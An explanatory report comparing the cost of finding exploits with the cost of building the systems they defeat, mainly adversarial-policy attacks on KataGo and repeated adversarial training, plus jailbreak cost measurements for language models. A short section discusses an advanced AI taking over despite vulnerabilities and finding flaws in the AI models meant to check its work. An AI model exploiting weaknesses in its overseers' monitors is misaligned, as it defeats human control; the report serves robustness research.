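# The cost of finding an exploit compared with the cost of building the system it defeats

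## What is being compared when an exploit is called cheap?

An exploit is a repeatable way to make a system fail that does not require the attacker to be better than the system at its own task. People have found exploits in game-playing programs, chatbot safeguards and commercial software, often for far less than the builders spent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacking program won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo, but was otherwise so poor at Go that human amateurs beat it.

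That percentage is the attack's 20.4 GPU-days divided by KataGo's 15,881, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor (here an Nvidia V100) running for one day. Its meaning depends on what each number covers. KataGo played those games without search, the look-ahead through possible moves that it normally uses, and without search it is about as strong as a weak professional. Training a superhuman Go program also takes less than 15,881 GPU-days. An early version of KataGo had already beaten older superhuman programs after 513 GPU-days of training. The attack used about 4% as much compute as was enough to reach superhuman play, which is about thirty times the percentage calculated from the compute used for the particular network that lost.

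### Four quantities and the work factor

In this report, the *target* is the system under attack. *Discovery cost* is everything an attacker spends to find the first working exploit, including failed attempts. *Use cost* is the cost of applying an exploit that is already known. *Building cost* is what the makers spent to create the target, and the *cost ratio* is discovery cost divided by building cost.

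Discovery cost comes from an older idea in security engineering, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a protection. For some protections, anyone can calculate the work factor. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person typing day and night at ten seconds a guess would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on both the protection and the attacker's tools.

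For most exploits, the cost can't be calculated this way, because the attacker is looking for a mistake and nobody knows in advance where it is or how long the search will take. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed an economic measure instead. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), he defined a system's "cost to break" as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". "Anyone" means that the figure is for the most efficient attacker, who may not be the one whose expenses are on record. "Expected" means that failed searches count too. If one search in five succeeds and each costs $1,000, the expected cost of a success is $5,000, even though the successful attacker spent only $1,000.

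Schechter's definition adds the cost of finding an exploit to the cost of using it, but it is often worth separating the two because an attacker pays for discovery only once. Schechter wrote that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided, as a footnote adds, that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. If discovery costs A and each use costs u, the average cost of a theft over n uses is A/n + u. An exploit that costs $1,000 to find and $5 to apply therefore costs an average of $15 per theft over a hundred thefts, which makes stealing $100 each time profitable.

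### What the count includes

The largest choice in counting the builder's cost is whether to include only the final training run or also the research behind it. Before the run that produces a released model, a company pays for trial runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. An attack that cost 1% as much as OpenAI's final runs would therefore have cost about 0.1% as much as its research and development compute. The estimates are rough; leaving out one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%.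 They also cover only computing, so adding salaries to the builder's cost would lower the ratio further.

Building cost can also mean what a second builder would pay. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the leader which ideas work can skip much of the exploration. That competitor might reproduce the result for a fraction of the original spending, which would make the same exploit more expensive by comparison.

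In the Go case, the attacker's 20.4 GPU-days cover the training of the strongest attacking program of its type. They leave out the earlier experiments against an older KataGo network that Wang and colleagues mention, and the working time of the paper's eleven authors. The figure for KataGo also excludes labour. It is a lower bound, because volunteers supplied the later part of the training on their own machines and Wang and colleagues had to extrapolate from an earlier, documented run. If KataGo took more than 15,881 GPU-days to train, the attacking program took less than 0.13% of KataGo's training compute.

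Exploit costs are also measured in different units. For jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures expert effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, measures cost in dollars, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a spread of more than a hundredfold among four leading models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's lowest figures, under $300 per jailbreak, count API credits, the fees for querying a model over the internet. A count of API credits omits expert time, and a count of expert effort omits computing costs. Either figure must be converted into the unit used for the building cost before a cost ratio can be calculated.

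A market price avoids some of this problem, since a seller has to cover labour, tools and failures. Schechter argues that if someone sells you a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break was at most $5,000. To get a lower bound, the maker offers a standing reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. After that, presumably, nobody can find another for less than the reward. Both bounds depend on people who can find flaws hearing about the offer and preferring the money to their other options.

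Computing power seems to be the cleanest unit, but the total depends on whose computing is counted. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) try to apply the work factor to language models. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim within a fixed number of tries. If ten tries are allowed, a model that an attack defeats on the first try and one that it defeats only on the tenth both score 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead add up the arithmetic operations used by the target, any model that helps the attacker write prompts, and the judge, a model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Running a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) over L tokens (word fragments) takes about 2NL operations. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens therefore uses about 32 trillion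 operations, while a target of the same size that writes 250 tokens uses about 4 trillion. Leaving out the judge would reduce the count for this attempt to a ninth. Even the full count excludes the work other researchers did to invent the attack methods, which is part of the cost of discovery.

Attackers rely heavily on other people's work, sometimes including the builder's. Wang and colleagues built their attack on KataGo's own open-source training system, which was far more efficient than those of earlier Go projects because of its refinements. They also used KataGo's published older versions as practice opponents of increasing strength. FAR.AI's jailbreak search started from jailbreaks that were already public. It is reasonable to leave such tools out of the cost of an attack when the attacker gets them free, but the resulting figure does not apply to a target whose makers publish nothing.

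The cost of an exploit also depends on access to the system it defeats. The Go attackers had a free copy of KataGo's network, which they could run on any position they liked, and they trained their program on about 92,000 games. When a system's owner keeps it on guarded servers, getting a copy might cost more than the rest of the attack.

### Dearer and relatively cheaper at once

Suppose these choices are settled and two targets, one cheap and one expensive, have been through the same accounting. A simple model of how discovery cost might depend on building cost is

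A = k·B^e

where A is discovery cost, B is building cost, k is a constant that reflects the attackers' skill and tools, and e is the *cost elasticity*: when building cost rises by one percent, discovery cost rises by about e percent. Dividing both sides by B gives the cost ratio:

A/B = k·B^(e−1)

The exponent in the second formula is smaller by one, and that is enough to send the two quantities in opposite directions. Take an invented target that cost $1 million to build and $10,000 to break, a ratio of 1%. A second target costs $100 million. If e is 0.5, discovery cost grows with the square root of building cost, so a target 100 times dearer costs 10 times more to break, or $100,000. The ratio has meanwhile fallen to a tenth of what it was, 0.1%. Other elasticities give very different answers for the same second target:

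| Elasticity e | Cost to find an exploit in the $100 million target | Cost ratio (1% for the $1 million target) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | $1 million | 1% |
| 1.5 | $10 million | 10% |

When e is between 0 and 1, exploits for systems that cost more to build are more expensive in dollars but cheaper relative to the build cost. Which comparison matters depends on the attacker. With e at 0.5, a hobbyist with $50,000 can afford the $10,000 exploit for the first target but not the $100,000 exploit for the second. A rival who always spends half a percent of what the builder spends has $5,000 for the first target, which is too little, and $500,000 for the second, which is five times what is needed.

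Given two targets, the elasticity is e = log(A₂/A₁) / log(B₂/B₁), where A is the cost of finding an exploit and B is the cost of building the target. Omitting the same share of building cost for both targets makes the ratio A/B wrong but leaves e unchanged. If the omitted share differs between them, e is wrong too. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but probably used more total development compute. If a jailbreak for GPT-5 cost more to find than one for GPT-4.5, e would be negative when building cost is measured by the final training run and probably positive when it is measured by total development compute.

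The constant k can also change. If attackers' tools become ten times more efficient between the first target and the second, the $100 million target in the example costs $10,000 to break, the same as the $1 million one, and anyone who had only the four dollar figures would conclude that e is zero. Real targets also come out in different years and differ in how much their makers spent on defence rather than capability. An elasticity calculated from two or three targets describes those cases but is an unreliable basis for forecasting the next one.

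### Weaker parties and stronger AI

Much of the interest in these numbers comes from people asking whether a weaker party, such as a human institution or a less capable AI, could defeat an AI that outclasses it. If strong systems always contain exploits, and finding one always costs a small fraction of what the system cost, then the weaker party does not have to lose. The Go result makes this seem plausible. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". In the same article, the computer scientist Huan Zhang says the result might superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time, but that the main lesson is that nobody fully understands the systems now in use.

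A low cost ratio alone does little to help the weaker party. KataGo's attackers practised against a frozen copy of the program, and in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that this matters a great deal. Nobody can play a human champion thousands of times and wipe the champion's memory after each game. Another commenter noted that human experts remember a trick that beat them, or hear about it, whereas a program keeps losing to it until someone retrains the program. A powerful AI that guarded its own code and learned from its defeats would be more like the champion than like KataGo. An attacker would have to steal a copy or search for an exploit in live encounters, and might get no second attempt if the first failed.

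The exploit also has to achieve something that matters. One commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that an AI could take over the world without being robust to every attack, as long as it had some resistance to attackers who cannot see inside it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI similarly counted the robustness problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An AI would meet that standard even if an attacker could trick it out of an extra 10% in every trade, forever. Such an exploit might cost almost nothing to find and leave the balance of power unchanged.

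In 2023, FAR.AI gave subjective odds of 20% that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the world, 45% that someone solves it afterwards and 35% that no one ever does. It worried mainly that, if the problem was unsolved, cheap exploits would help the stronger side. Many plans for controlling an advanced AI rely on other AI models to train it or check its work. Those models have flaws too, and the advanced AI may be best placed to look for them.

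## How much did it cost to beat superhuman Go programs?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player removes an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go suits this comparison because KataGo's builders and its attackers used the same kind of training, much of the same code and similar hardware, so both efforts can be measured in GPU-days.

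### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo learns by playing millions of games against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Its creator, David Wu, describes its neural network in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates which side will win.

KataGo combines this network with a tree search. From the position on the board, the program follows one line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, then returns to the start and follows another line. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of these passes before each move. One visit means no search at all: the program plays straight from the policy output. At each step along a line, the search picks the move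 c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P(c) is the move's probability in the policy output, n(c) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. Suppose the search has visited move X 80 times and move Y 19 times. X has an average value of 0.20 and a policy probability of 0.5, while Y has an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.4. X scores 0.27 and Y scores 0.32, so the next visit goes to Y because it has had far fewer visits. More visits let the search correct a mistaken initial estimate from the network, but only once the search extends far enough ahead to reach positions that reveal the mistake.

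The search usually finds better moves than the policy output alone, so training adjusts the policy output to match the search's choices and the value output to match the actual winner. The improved network makes the next searches better, and the cycle repeats. Wu's main run played 4.2 million games in 19 days on about 27 V100 processors, which gives the figure of 513 GPU-days.

Self-play removes many weaknesses during training, because a weakness that comes up in these games makes one of the two copies lose. It doesn't correct weaknesses in the kinds of positions that neither copy ever plays towards.

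### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues turned this method into an attack by training *adversarial policies*, game-playing agents whose only purpose is to beat one particular target. They used only the outputs of their copy of KataGo's network, not its internal parameters, and KataGo did not learn during the attack.

The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own turns, because otherwise it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

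The attacking program also searched differently. In self-play, a program can assume that its opponent chooses moves the way it does, because the opponent is a copy. When the attacker's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it instead drew a reply from the policy output of KataGo's network. This predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also built a more faithful version that ran a full KataGo search to predict each reply, but this multiplied the attacker's computing by the number of visits KataGo used. They used the simpler version for the main training.

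The attacking program began as a random network, which would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an old, weaker version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%. KataGo's training code also helped, because it trains the network to predict extra details, such as which player will own each point, so the network can learn even from lost games.

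The attacking network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the target's 40, and needed about 1/48 as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

### The passing exploit and the cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues first trained a program against a curriculum of six versions of KataGo, all playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and the resulting program won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on the board. This happened in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move in every game, its value output gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. Its score estimate had it ahead by about 135 points on average, when it was actually one move from losing by about 86.

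Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, and by that custom KataGo would have won many of these games. Wang and colleagues argue that the losses were not a technicality, because KataGo played under the rules it had trained on most often and was set to use, with its optional human-style settings switched off.

A more serious limitation is that the exploit mostly fails when KataGo searches even a little. At 8 visits, the attacking program's win rate fell to about 15%. A more faithful, more compute-intensive model of KataGo raised it to 88%, but that version won only 8% of games at 16 visits, and neither version could beat KataGo at 32. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. So the well-known figure of 0.13% is what it took to beat a professional-level player, and this exploit never beat KataGo at superhuman strength.

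Without search, KataGo also lost to attacks that needed no training. A script that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played black. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to a script that played random legal moves anywhere on the board. Neither script did well once KataGo had four visits of search.

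Wang and colleagues stopped the passing exploit with a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacking program then lost all 1,000 test games. KataGo lost little strength, but the rule created a new weakness in positions where passing is the right move, and another attacking program found it.

They then repeated the procedure against KataGo with the rule in place. The new curriculum had 28 stages. It began with eleven versions of KataGo without search, then used the strongest one with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. This training produced the *cyclic exploit*, in which KataGo builds a large group of stones in a ring and fails to detect that the attacker is surrounding it, often until one move before the capture. A human with only a few months' experience might have seen the danger. Wu guesses that information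 travels around the ring inside the network and the same empty points get counted repeatedly, so KataGo rates the group as much safer than it is.

The table shows the compute used for the passing exploit and for the cyclic exploit at three stages of its training. The target took an estimated 15,881 GPU-days to train. "With the rule" means KataGo had the restriction on passing.

| Attacking program | GPU-days | Share of the target's training | Multiple of 513 GPU-days | Games won |
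|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploit | 20.4 | 0.13% | 0.04 | 99.9% without search; none with the rule |
| Cyclic exploit, early | 749.6 | 4.7% | 1.5 | 64.6% at 4,096 visits, with the rule |
| Cyclic exploit, later | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 2.4 | 94% at 4,096 visits, with the rule |
| Cyclic exploit, final | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 4.3 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits; 82% at one million; 72% at ten million |

Training the final cyclic program took 109 times as much compute as training the passing program, but only 11 times as many games, about a million against 92,000. The difference comes from search, because much of the attacker's compute went to running KataGo. In a practice game against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker has to run all 4,096 visits for each of KataGo's moves, and the last stages of the curriculum used up to 32 times as many. The cyclic program trained on less than 2% as many games as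 KataGo did.

This also explains why the second half of the compute added so little. Going from 1,206 to 2,223 GPU-days raised the win rate at 4,096 visits (with the rule) by less than two percentage points. The extra compute went on practice against much heavier search. If discovery cost means the compute needed to find the first working exploit, 750 GPU-days is arguably the better figure, since by then the program was already winning almost two games in three against a KataGo far stronger than any human.

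Search makes KataGo harder to beat, but not hard enough to be a practical defence. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, yet the attacking program still won 36 of 50 games using 600 visits. (With so few games, the true win rate could be from just under 60% to the low 80s.) Wang and colleagues also took ten losing positions from games against an earlier version of the attacking program and gave KataGo more time on each. With half a million visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained program's traps became inescapable earlier, about 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from its wins against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

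### Which building cost?

Wang and colleagues estimated that training KataGo's network took 15,881 GPU-days. They started with the one long run that KataGo's developers documented, which used up to 46 GPUs and took 6,730 GPU-days. After volunteers trained the network further, it had learned from about 2.4 times as much data, so they multiplied the 6,730 GPU-days by that factor.

They call the result a lower bound because the volunteers' phase used larger networks and longer searches, so each piece of data should have taken more compute. That is probably right, but the true total could be below 15,881 if KataGo reused many more stored network evaluations in that phase. Such reuse typically saves 20% to 50% of the compute in a search. The total can't be below 6,730, and at that figure the final cyclic exploit would have taken 33% as much compute as building KataGo.

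The attacker's compute figure is also an estimate, because Wang and colleagues trained on four newer types of graphics processor and converted the time to V100 days by measuring how fast each type generated games.

The other possible figure for building the system is the 513 GPU-days used to train Wu's original KataGo. That program won 239, 246 and 254 games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's Go program, which had itself won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The final cyclic exploit took over four times as much compute as training this superhuman version of KataGo. Even the early version of the exploit, with its 64.6% win rate, took about one and a half times as much.

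The original KataGo network, trained for 513 GPU-days, was clearly superhuman only when it searched at length before each move. On a rating scale where the best human stood at 3,845, Wang and colleagues conservatively estimate that the network rated at least 4,395 with 80,000 visits per move. With 1,600 visits, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 3,560, so the network may not have been superhuman with shorter searches.

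Still, finding the exploit that worked against KataGo at full strength cost more than training a Go program that could beat human champions. This seriously weakens a popular reading of the Go result, that an attacker with few resources can beat a superhuman AI for a fraction of what superhuman ability costs.

The comparison does not show that the attackers could have beaten this particular target with less compute by playing well. By a rough estimate from Wang and colleagues' ratings, the 513-GPU-day network would usually lose to it. With 1,600 visits, that network rates about 823 points above the target playing without search, while the target with 512 visits rates about 1,762 points above its own no-search level. Every 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so the 939-point gap means the older network should win about one game in 220. The cyclic program won 97% of its games against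 the same target, even when the target searched eight times as much. These ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. The attacking programs badly violate this assumption, but it is a reasonable approximation for two versions of KataGo trained in the same way.

After reaching the level of the original KataGo, the developers and volunteers put in roughly thirty times as much training again, and the resulting network still lost to a novice-level program, so the lower building cost does not explain the flaw. Wang and colleagues did not separately attack the 513-GPU-day network. That leaves two building costs but only one discovery cost, which is not enough to calculate an elasticity.

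ELF OpenGo is a third possible baseline. Facebook used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks to train it, or roughly 27,000 GPU-days, and the cyclic exploit would be 8% of that. But this comparison makes the attack look too efficient, because the attackers reused Wu's training improvements, which let KataGo train with about one-fiftieth of ELF's compute. Most of the saving would come from these better methods, which would also reduce the compute needed to train a normal Go program.

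### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta made a similar attack on a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), they sought a general way to estimate a program's worst case. In game theory, the *best response* to a fixed opponent is the strategy that does as well as possible against it, and the opponent's *exploitability* is how much better that strategy does than it would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute a best response for a game as large as Go, but any trained attacker gives a lower limit on exploitability, because the best response must do at least as well.

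When Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker directly against the replica examining 800 positions per move, the attacker won about 20% of its games. They report win rates around 90% with a curriculum that started the replica at one position per move and raised it to 800 in seven stages. Wang and colleagues give lower numbers for the same experiment, 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 positions. They also estimate that the replica's strength was between that of a top-300 player in the world and slightly better than any human. The replica is a weaker target than KataGo at 4,096 visits, and its strength is less certain.

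The compute figures give only a rough indication of relative cost, not a ratio. Timbers and colleagues trained their attackers for 100,000 learning steps, an eighth of AlphaZero's 800,000. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to generate games and 4 of its older TPUv2 chips for learning, but the main paper gives no running time, so the total chip-days can't be calculated. The one-eighth figure is also uncertain because it applies to a single training run. If each of the seven curriculum stages had been a full-length run, the total would be 700,000 steps, nearly as many as AlphaZero's.

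In a side result that is easier to interpret, they trained two AlphaZero-style programs that differed only in how the value output learned. The second won about 77% of the games between them but was easier to exploit. Attackers trained without the curriculum won about 40% of their games against the second program and 20% against the first.

### Finding the exploit and using it

Once the cyclic exploit had been found, using it took no GPU-days. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team behind the KataGo attack, studied the attacking program's games and learned to use the exploit by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the online server KGS, a customised KataGo unconnected to the research team. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and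 another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The attacking program itself transferred much less well to other Go programs. Wang and colleagues ran it unchanged, and it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even those few wins are remarkable, because the best human players almost never beat either system, and the attacking program ranked among beginners after more than 2,300 games against the public. It didn't win more often because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing a different program. The passing program was even more specialised. As it trained, it came to win almost every game against the newest KataGo network, while its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%.

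Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did, so he only had to read some game records to find an exploit for Leela Zero. An attacker starting from nothing might have needed about as much compute as the attack on KataGo took. Dividing that attack's 2,223 GPU-days by the compute used to build one program therefore overstates the compute needed per system exploited, because several programs shared the flaw and only one team had to search for it.

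As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no one had exploited the ring-shaped groups before, or knew that a player could produce them at will. This is odd, because KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a sparring partner and to analyse their games. People already knew that some Go programs misread ladders, which are long chains of forced moves that run across the board, and that some misplayed certain complicated openings. Wu had dealt with these weaknesses in KataGo by adding special code or extra training positions. The ring-shaped groups rarely come up in normal play, however, and KataGo's own training had run through about 57 million games without fixing the problem.

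Years of heavy use are weak evidence that a system has no exploits that are cheap to find. People who play against a Go program to improve or to analyse their own games aren't looking for its weaknesses, and they have little reason to try moves that look terrible. A deliberate search for an exploit needed about a million games to find one.

The same history suggests that 2,223 GPU-days may be well above Schechter's "cost to break". The team that used them did not know where to look, whereas a good player with a hunch about ring-shaped groups could have tested it at home on a free copy of KataGo. KataGo's developers have been adding positions with such groups to its training since December 2022, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new cyclic attacks that beat the retrained program.

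## Did defending the Go programs make the next exploit more expensive?

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic exploit was already under way. This is a mild form of *adversarial training*, which means training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developers later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, as Go players online found more ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudged. The original cyclic program, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, lost all 50 games against the retrained May 2023 network at only 32 visits.

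Wang and colleagues then resumed training the cyclic program, this time against the retrained networks. After another 1,154.9 GPU-days, the program won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, using a slightly different form of the same exploit. The defence had worked against a fixed opponent but not against an *adaptive attack*, one that attackers develop against the defended system.

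So a known exploit may take little effort to block, while a way around the block also takes little effort to find. Blocking it could still be worthwhile if each block makes the next exploit harder to find. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this, because the renewed training used more compute for each point of win rate than the original attack had. They thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

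### KataGo's defence after another year

Tom Tseng and four colleagues, most of them from the team behind the original attack, tested KataGo's later networks and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. They put the training compute of the original target at 21,681 GPU-days, up from 15,881 in the earlier paper. By that estimate, the original cyclic exploit took 10% as much compute as training its target, not 14%.

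The researchers' first target was the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had taken 33,482 GPU-days to train and had undergone a year of adversarial training. They wanted to see whether an attacker would find something other than the cyclic exploit, so they started from a snapshot of the cyclic program saved after 164 GPU-days, before it had learned that exploit. The new program won 91% of its games against the target at 512 visits. They estimate that the target is superhuman from 64 visits upwards. The attack used 1,865 GPU-days of compute in total, or 6% of the target's.

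It won with what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal. The attacker then uses the spare move to revive a group of its stones. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The flaw probably wasn't a side effect of the defence, since KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

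The 1,865 GPU-days include some wasted effort. At one stage the attacking program learned to drag out its games, and 59% of them reached the move limit. Tseng and colleagues had to penalise such games twice before the program stopped doing this.

The gift attack weakens quickly once KataGo searches beyond about 1,000 visits, but the cyclic exploit does not. Tseng and colleagues trained the renewed cyclic program for another 1,098 GPU-days, after which it won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic program's win rate had dropped to 3%, and the gift program lost all of its roughly 200 test games.

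Tseng and colleagues then took the cyclic program of May 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network, which took only 293 GPU-days. The retrained program won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, by luring KataGo into a bigger, more oblong ring. They suspect that the previous attack had taken longer because of its slow curriculum and some bad luck, not because the December network was harder to beat.

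The exploits also varied in how hard they were to use by hand. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits by copying the first of these two cyclic programs. When he copied the one with the bigger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo without search.

Tseng and colleagues write that retraining the original cyclic program took 8% as much compute as the defence. That figure appears to be the 1,448 GPU-days of attack training after the original program, divided by the 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo used between December 2022 and May 2024. But nearly all of that compute went on ordinary games that would have made KataGo stronger anyway. If 0.3% of the games began from cyclic positions and each took as much compute as any other game, the defence itself used about 55 GPU-days, and the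 attackers used about 26 times as much.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the original KataGo network until it could beat the original cyclic program. Then they trained the attacker until it could beat the improved network, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, about 18% of the KataGo network's training games were against the latest attacker. The rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary strength.

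| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The defence column shows that blocking a known exploit takes little compute. The first round used 61 GPU-days, more than it needed, because the target's win rate had levelled off after 14 GPU-days. With 256 visits of search, each new version of the target soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, though it rarely reached 100%.

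The compute figures in the attack column are harder to compare across rounds. Rounds 6 and 8 used little compute, but Tseng and colleagues cut them short, and the resulting attackers did badly against targets with 16 or more visits. Round 4 used a lot, partly because of a poor curriculum, which they think wasted 420 GPU-days. Still, in the first two rounds an attacker could train against targets with 1,024 visits within 439 GPU-days, and no attacker in later rounds got that far.

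The final network beat all the attackers it had trained against. It was still superhuman, but the defence had weakened it somewhat, and the original KataGo won 66% of the games between them at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker, which the final network had not trained against, beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker from the start took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the compute used to train the target.

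An outside attacker would not have had those nine rounds of practice, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program against the final network, again starting from the 164-GPU-day snapshot. The new program found another cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days in total, just under 5% of the target's compute. A second program, which started from the original cyclic program and trained for another 211 GPU-days, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

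These percentages are relative to the 28,296 GPU-days used to build the final network, which unusually include about 6,330 spent on the attackers it trained against. Including them is reasonable because the defence could not have happened without them. If only the network's own training is counted, the ninth-round attacker used 33% as much compute as the network, and the fresh attacker used 6.4%.

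### Why attackers kept the advantage

Over the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much compute as defence, yet Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. Both can be true because the ratio is between the compute used to find an exploit and the compute used to teach the target to resist an exploit already found. The attacker has to find a strategy that works by playing many games against a target that runs its own search. The defender starts with a working example of the exploit and a network that already plays superb Go.

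The defence required few resources, but it protected against only one version of the exploit. To a human, the attacks from all nine rounds are the same trick, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others. An amateur would capture the stones inside the ring before the ring was in danger. KataGo's network did not generalise in this way, so changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it was enough to make the exploit work again.

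The defender also can't train against an attack that nobody has found. By the time the final network was ready, Tseng and colleagues had used 282 GPU-days on defence and 4,109 on the attacks the network learned from, not counting the original cyclic program. The new attacker then needed less than a third of that total to win four games in five at 512 visits. Since finding attacks was the bottleneck, a way of finding them with less compute would have helped the defence too.

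Their judgement is less secure when the target searches heavily. The only attacker that reliably beat the final network at 4,096 visits had trained alongside it from the start. Its success proves that an exploit existed, but not that an outsider could have found one with little compute. The fresh attacker had stopped improving at that level, but this is weak evidence that more training would not have helped, because the original cyclic program made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

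### What to do with inherited compute

The third defence used a transformer, the design behind most language models, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across much of the board. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that, at 65,536 visits, it is slightly stronger than the best human ever. A version with slightly weaker settings won two of three games against professionals.

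The original cyclic program, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The ring problem therefore isn't limited to convolutional networks. As training made the transformer stronger, it lost more often to the original cyclic program, and so did a small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. The cyclic program had learned its strategy against strong opponents and may work better against them, so this doesn't show that stronger networks are easier to exploit in general.

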